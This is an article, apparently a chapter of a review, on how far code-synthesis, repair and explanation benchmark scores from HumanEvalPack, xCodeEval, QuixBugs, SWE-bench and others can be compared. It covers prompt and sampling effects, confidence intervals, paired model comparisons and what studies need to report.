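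Some developers have stopped using SWE-bench. The main coding comparison in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) uses five other benchmarks. One of them, ProgramBench, comes from the SWE-bench team and requires models to build whole programs from scratch.

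## How far results from different benchmarks can be compared

The eight cases differ in almost everything that can affect a score. In this table, MultiPL-E represents the three translated benchmarks, and the QuixBugs row follows the rules of ChatGPT's best-known test on it:

| Benchmark and task | Model sees | Model returns | What counts as success | Attempts per problem | Problems per language | Languages | Same problems in each? |
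|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeXGLUE, synthesis | Comment, names and types in the class | Function | Similarity (CodeBLEU) | 1 | 2,000 | 1 | – |
| CodeXGLUE, repair | Faulty method | Whole method | Identical to the developer's fix | 1 | 12,380 | 1 | – |
| CodeXGLUE, explanation | Function | Summary | Similarity (BLEU) | 1 | 52,561 in total | 6 | No |
| MultiPL-E, synthesis | Header and docstring | Function body | Passes all tests | 200, averaged | Up to 161 and 401 | 19 | Yes |
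| QuixBugs, repair | Faulty program | Fix, or exact description of it | Judged correct by hand | 4, any | 40 | 2 (Python tested) | Yes |
| Buscemi's tasks, synthesis | Task in one phrase | Whole program with a test | Runs | 10, averaged | 40 | 10 | Yes |
| LeetCode, synthesis | Problem, examples and header | Function | Passes all tests in time | 1 | 728 | 5 | Yes |
| xCodeEval, synthesis | Problem and sample cases | Whole program | Passes all tests | 5, any | 106 | 11 | Yes |
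| xCodeEval, repair | The same, plus a faulty program | Whole program | Passes all tests | 5, any | 183 to 739 | 11 | No |
| HumanEvalPack, synthesis | Docstring, usually with header | Function | Passes all tests | 20, averaged (GPT-4: 1) | 164 | 6 | Yes |
| HumanEvalPack, repair | Faulty function and tests | Function | Passes all tests | 20, averaged (GPT-4: 1) | 164 | 6 | Yes |
| HumanEvalPack, explanation | Function without docstring | Short description | Same model rebuilds a working function | 20, averaged (GPT-4: 1) | 164 | 6 | Yes |
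| EvalPlus, synthesis | Header and docstring | Function body | Passes about 764 tests | 1, or 200 averaged | 164 | 1 | – |
| Multi-SWE-bench, repair | Issue and repository | Patch | Passes both sets of tests | 1 | 2,132 in total | 8 | No |

Scores from two rows are rarely comparable unless the other columns match. However, a mismatch doesn't undermine a conclusion if removing it would only make the conclusion stronger. Khan and colleagues note that ChatGPT scored 65.8% on HumanEval at pass@1 but only about 30% on xCodeEval's synthesis problems at pass@5. Extra attempts can only raise a score, so the gap would be even wider with equal attempts.

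### Is repair easier than synthesis?

Two of the papers give opposite answers. Muennighoff and colleagues describe repair as the hardest HumanEvalPack task for most models. Khan and colleagues conclude that repair was relatively easy for ChatGPT because it didn't have to write a whole program. Much of the disagreement comes from what the repair prompt contained:

| Model and benchmark | Repair prompt | Synthesis | Repair | Difference in points |
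|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, HumanEvalPack | Faulty code and tests | 78.3% | 47.8% | −30.5 |
| OctoCoder, HumanEvalPack | Faulty code and tests | 35.5% | 27.0% | −8.5 |
| StarCoder, HumanEvalPack | Faulty code and tests, as an instruction | 27.6% | 13.4% | −14.2 |
| StarCoder, HumanEvalPack | Faulty code and tests, in its training format | 27.6% | 30.5% | +2.9 |
| GPT-4, HumanEvalPack | Faulty code and docstring | 78.3% | 80.7% | +2.4 |
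| OctoCoder, HumanEvalPack | Faulty code and docstring | 35.5% | 48.7% | +13.2 |
| StarCoder, HumanEvalPack | Faulty code and docstring, in its training format | 27.6% | 50.1% | +22.5 |
| ChatGPT, xCodeEval | Faulty code and problem description | 30.5% | 55.1% | +24.6 |

GPT-4's repair score on HumanEvalPack rose by 32.9 points when the docstring replaced the tests in the prompt, although the bugs and the number of attempts stayed the same. In all four rows where the repair prompt included a description, the model did better on repair than on synthesis. The xCodeEval result therefore agrees with the docstring version of HumanEvalPack and conflicts only with the version that supplies tests. The StarCoder rows show that prompt format can also determine which task looks harder.

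GPT-4 scored 2.4 points higher on repair than on synthesis, and ChatGPT scored 24.6 points higher, but GPT-4 had less room to improve. As a share of synthesis failures, the gains are 11% for GPT-4, 20% for OctoCoder, 31% for StarCoder and 35% for ChatGPT. More than half of GPT-4's gain came from Go. Its average gain in the other five languages was 1.2 points, and in JavaScript it repaired four fewer functions than it had written from scratch.

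Repair scores also depend on where the bugs came from. HumanEvalPack's planted bugs and xCodeEval's natural ones are both in programs that are usually close to working. ChatGPT's own failed LeetCode programs were often much further from working, and ChatGPT repaired only 16% of those that gave wrong answers. This doesn't show that repair is harder than synthesis, because the sample contains only problems that ChatGPT had already failed.

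Repair can be easier than synthesis even without a description of the problem. In the AtCoder test by Zhang and colleagues, ChatGPT repaired 34% of the faulty programs in the first round without a description, but solved only 19% of the problems from scratch, even with ten attempts at each. A model can sometimes infer what a program is meant to do from nearly correct code. However, easy contest problems attract more submissions, so many of the bugs may have come from the easier problems.

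ChatGPT's average gain of 24.6 points on repair is hard to interpret because xCodeEval uses different problems for the two tasks. The average includes a loss of 6.6 points in C++ and a gain of 57.4 in JavaScript. Across Python, Java and C++, the average gain is only 1.1 points. Repair scores are higher in ten of the eleven languages, but the size of the difference depends heavily on which bugs the benchmark includes for each language.

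Finally, the number of attempts can change which task looks easier. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of repairing any bug on each attempt, but always solves the same quarter of synthesis problems and never solves the rest. Its repair score rises from 20% at pass@1 to 67% at pass@5, while its synthesis score stays at 25%. Khan and colleagues compared the tasks at pass@5, so their result might differ at pass@1.

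These results suggest that when a model has a description of what the code should do, adding a nearly correct program usually helps, and helps weaker models most. When the model has to infer the code's purpose from tests, repair is often harder than writing the function from a description. A cleaner comparison would combine HumanEvalPack's shared functions and docstrings with mistakes that programmers made naturally.

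### Where differences between languages come from

In ChatGPT's xCodeEval scores, C++ ranks first of the eleven languages for synthesis, first as a translation target and last for repair. JavaScript ranks ninth for synthesis, tenth as a translation target and first for repair. No single ranking of ChatGPT's skill in these languages could explain the results on all three tasks.

Several experiments give an idea of how much other factors contribute:

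| What changed | What stayed the same | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bugs for each language (xCodeEval), or the same bugs in all (HumanEvalPack) | The task, but not the model | Repair scores span 57 points, or 7 |
| Problems from HumanEval, or from MBPP | InCoder and the translation method | Python is ahead of JavaScript, TypeScript and PHP, or behind them |
| Perl prompt names the arguments, or doesn't | Codex and the problems | 8 points |
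| One fixed temperature, or 20 temperatures | ChatGPT and the synthesis problems | 18 points in Rust |
| Success means passing the tests, or running to the end | ChatGPT's LeetCode answers | Python leads C++ by 5 points, or 9 |

Cassano and colleagues used the same compilers to translate the HumanEval and MBPP problems from Python into other languages. On HumanEval, InCoder did significantly better in Python than in any other language, but on MBPP it did significantly better in TypeScript, JavaScript and PHP than in Python. The ranking of languages can therefore depend on the choice of problems, even when a benchmark gives every language the same ones.

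Translation seems to matter less, because replacing Python vocabulary in the docstrings raised Codex's scores only slightly. A badly translated test can still invalidate an individual problem.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts existing code, so it can be calculated without choosing a set of problems. Cassano and colleagues compared Codex's pass@1 scores with published perplexities for 11 languages and found no strong correlation. Codex's perplexity was highest, meaning worst, for JavaScript and TypeScript, two of its best languages by pass@1. This evidence is weak because the perplexities probably came from an older version of Codex, but it gives no reason to prefer perplexity to tests.

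Codex scored 23 to 28 points lower in R, D and Racket than in Python. No single change in the table moved scores on shared problems by that much, so Codex was very probably worse at those three languages. A gap of less than about ten points could easily come from the prompt or the sampling settings.

Even a real gap between languages may reflect only one part of programming, such as writing code that compiles. Khan and colleagues report that ChatGPT's Python programs had no compilation errors, but that the number of tests passed was fairly similar across languages. ChatGPT also tended to pass different tests in different languages, so similar totals didn't mean it had solved the same problems.

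### How precise a single score is

A benchmark contains only some of the problems that its makers could have chosen. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the problems as a random sample from a much larger imaginary set. With one answer per problem, the standard error of a score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of problems solved and n is the number of problems. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. These are the intervals for a score of 50%:

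| Benchmark | Problems | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| QuixBugs | 40 | ±15.5 points |
| xCodeEval, synthesis | 106 | ±9.5 points |
| HumanEval and HumanEvalPack, one language | 164 | ±7.7 points |
| LeetCode study | 728 | ±3.6 points |
| Multi-SWE-bench, all languages | 2,132 | ±2.1 points |

Drawing more answers per problem reduces the noise from the model's varying answers, but not the noise from the choice of problems. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the problems. Drawing two answers per problem instead of one cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, four cut it by half, and unlimited answers would cut it by only two-thirds. For HumanEval, a two-thirds cut would narrow the interval from ±7.7 to ±4.4 points.

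The answers to one problem aren't independent tests of a model. In each language, Codex generated 200 answers to each of up to 161 HumanEval problems. Treating these as 32,200 independent results would give a standard error of about 0.3 points, which is far too small.

Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Greedy decoding turns a 60% chance of success on a problem into either 0% or 100%. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the part of the variance that sampling more answers per problem can't remove.

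The formula works badly for small benchmarks and for scores near 0% or 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated results with a known success rate. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval instead.

On QuixBugs, o1-preview fixed 38 of 40 bugs. The usual formula gives an interval of 88% to 102% for this result, which includes impossible values, while the Wilson interval is 83% to 99%. For a perfect 40 out of 40, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, while the Wilson interval is 91% to 100%. The choice hardly matters for a HumanEval score of 50%, where both methods give a margin of about 7.6 or 7.7 points either way.

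Both methods assume that the problems are independent, which is doubtful when many come from the same project. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of drawing tasks from the same repositories, using public results from SWE-bench Verified. When 40 tasks were chosen at random, a system's score typically varied by 7.1 points from one selection to another. With 20 tasks from each of two repositories, it varied by 9.0 points, so those 40 tasks were about as informative as 26 random ones.

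Much of this effect came from differences in difficulty between repositories. The effect would probably be smaller for the 42 to 44 issues per language in SWE-bench Multilingual, since each language's issues come from more than two projects. Still, an interval based only on the number of issues is likely to be too narrow.

### Comparing two models on the same problems

Two models often succeed on many of the same problems because some are easy for both, and they fail together on the hard ones. A paired comparison takes this into account by looking at the difference between the models on each problem. Miller gives the standard error of the difference between models A and B as

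SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B)

where r is the correlation between their results on individual problems. If r is zero, pairing makes no difference. If r is 0.5 and the two models have equal standard errors, pairing reduces the error by 29%.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates that two typical models scoring near 50% on HumanEval must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant, or by 8 points if their results are paired by problem. Also averaging many answers per problem reduces the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

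The changes of rank in the EvalPlus study result from small leads on HumanEval+. The largest is Phind-CodeLlama's 3.7-point lead over ChatGPT, which is less than half of what a typical paired comparison of single answers would need to distinguish two models.

The drop in ChatGPT's own score, from 73.2% to 63.4%, is much more certain. The 95% intervals for the two scores overlap, but both scores come from the same 164 answers. EvalPlus ran those answers against additional tests, which could only turn passes into failures, and 16 answers that had passed then failed.

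ChatGPT's 19 fixes and Codex's 21 on QuixBugs can also be compared program by program, because Sobania and colleagues published a table of individual results:

| | Codex fixed it | Codex didn't |
|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT fixed it** | 10 | 9 |
| **ChatGPT didn't** | 11 | 10 |

Only the 20 programs that one model fixed and the other didn't can show a difference between Codex and ChatGPT. Codex fixed 11 of these and ChatGPT fixed 9. If both models were equally likely to be the one that fixed each program, a split at least this uneven would occur 82% of the time. Codex would have needed to fix at least 15 of the 20 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

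Pairing the results by program adds almost no precision to this comparison because the two models' successes are practically uncorrelated. ChatGPT fixed 19 of the 40 programs and Codex fixed 21. Sobania and colleagues found the similar totals unsurprising because both models belong to the same family. But both models fixed ten of the same programs, about as many as two unrelated systems with those totals would share by chance, and together they fixed 30.

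ChatGPT's answers vary between requests, so its total is uncertain even for someone interested only in these 40 programs and not in how well they represent others. If each program's success rate over the four requests is taken as its true rate, repeating the experiment would typically change ChatGPT's total by one or two programs, which is as large as Codex's lead.

A statistically significant difference can still come from an unfair comparison. ChatGPT fixed 16 programs that the standard repair tools didn't, and the tools fixed four that ChatGPT didn't. Chance alone would produce such an uneven split only about 1% of the time. But the tools worked in Java and had the tests, while ChatGPT worked in Python without the tests, and a significance test can't correct for those differences.

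When many models are compared, some pairs will seem to differ by chance. EvalPlus tested 26 models, which makes 325 pairs. If all 26 were equally good, about 16 pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends paired comparison to larger groups of models with an analysis of variance, which first tests whether the models differ at all.

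### What an average over languages hides

OctoCoder's average repair score on HumanEvalPack is 27.0% and WizardCoder's is 25.7%, but WizardCoder scored higher in four of the six languages:

| Language | WizardCoder | OctoCoder |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 31.8% | 30.4% |
| JavaScript | 29.5% | 28.4% |
| Java | 30.7% | 30.6% |
| Go | 30.4% | 30.2% |
| C++ | 18.7% | 26.1% |
| Rust | 13.0% | 16.5% |
| **Average** | 25.7% | 27.0% |

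WizardCoder led in four languages, but by less than 1.5 points in each, so the two models were about equal there. OctoCoder's higher average comes from C++ and, to a lesser extent, Rust. Without those two languages, WizardCoder would have the higher average, at 30.6% to 29.9%. The ranking therefore depends on which languages the benchmark includes.

Sometimes an average across languages describes none of them well. InstructCodeT5+, another open model from 2023, averaged 3.5% on HumanEvalPack's explanation task, but it scored 20.8% in Python and at most 0.1% in each of the other five languages.

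xCodeEval's translation results vary even more. ChatGPT averaged 45.1% over 110 pairs of languages, but its scores ranged from 2.5% for PHP to Kotlin up to 89.4% for C to C++. Each source language contributed only 40 programs, so the score for any single pair is imprecise.

Averages across languages also depend on how much weight each language gets. Changing the weights shifts ChatGPT's average repair score on xCodeEval by about seven points, so researchers have to state whether they count every language or every problem equally.

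An average over a parallel benchmark is also less precise than an average over the same number of independent items. HumanEvalPack's 984 bugs come from only 164 functions, and a function that is hard in Python is probably hard in Go. Miller found this effect in MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics questions, each in ten natural languages. Accounting for the repeated questions raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

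Qiu uses a standard formula from survey research for this effect. If each problem appears m times and ρ is the correlation between its versions, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). The MGSM figures imply a correlation of about 0.28. If the versions of each problem in HumanEvalPack's six languages had the same correlation, the interval around GPT-4's average repair score would widen from ±3.1 to ±4.9 points. The correlation could be higher or lower for code, but readers can't calculate it from a paper that reports only the average.

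### What a study needs to report

Each of these details changed a published score, or the reading of one, by enough to affect a comparison:

| Detail | Example of its effect |
|---|---|
| Model version and date | Published scores for GPT-4 on HumanEval range from 67% to 88.4% |
| Information in the prompt | GPT-4's repair score is 47.8% with tests and 80.7% with a docstring |
| Format of the prompt | StarCoder's repair score is 13.4% as an instruction and 30.5% in its training format |
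| Number of attempts and how they count | ChatGPT fixed 8 QuixBugs programs on average with one attempt and 19 with four |
| Temperature | ChatGPT's synthesis score in Rust is 10.3% with 20 temperatures and 28.2% with one |
| Definition of success | 79% of ChatGPT's C++ answers on LeetCode ran to the end and 45% were correct |
| Version of the tests | GPT-4 scored 88.4% on HumanEval and 76.2% on HumanEval+ |
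| Number and choice of problems in each language | ChatGPT's xCodeEval repair scores span 57 points across separate sets of bugs |

Studies of agents should also report the agent program, the budget and any feedback from tests. Compiler and library versions matter too, especially when a model does unexpectedly badly in one language.

Miller recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error with every score, and the number of groups if some questions are related. For comparisons between models, Miller also recommends reporting the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation. Results for each problem are even more useful because other researchers can use them to calculate all these figures. For example, readers can use Sobania and colleagues' table to work out ChatGPT's single-attempt score and its overlap with Codex, neither of which the paper reports.

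Software for the statistics is easy to find. Miller notes that Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework, calculates standard errors automatically. Bowyer and colleagues released a Python library for Bayesian intervals in 2025, and Wang's interactive website has paired comparisons for more than 100,000 pairs of models. SWE-bench publishes unusually detailed results. In November 2026, Qiu found task-by-task results for 135 systems in its public records for SWE-bench Verified. None of these tools can recover a prompt or temperature that a study didn't report.

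Surveys supply much less of the information needed to compare results. The 2026 survey by Jiang and colleagues covers code generation and translation in several languages. Its table of benchmarks gives the year, languages and tasks of each, but not the number of problems, the number of attempts or the uncertainty of the scores. Even the languages and tasks listed can be misleading. The entry for xCodeEval lists 17 languages beside generation, translation and retrieval, but only retrieval covers all 17, while generation and translation cover 11. The entry also omits xCodeEval's repair task, although the table lists repair for CodeXGLUE.
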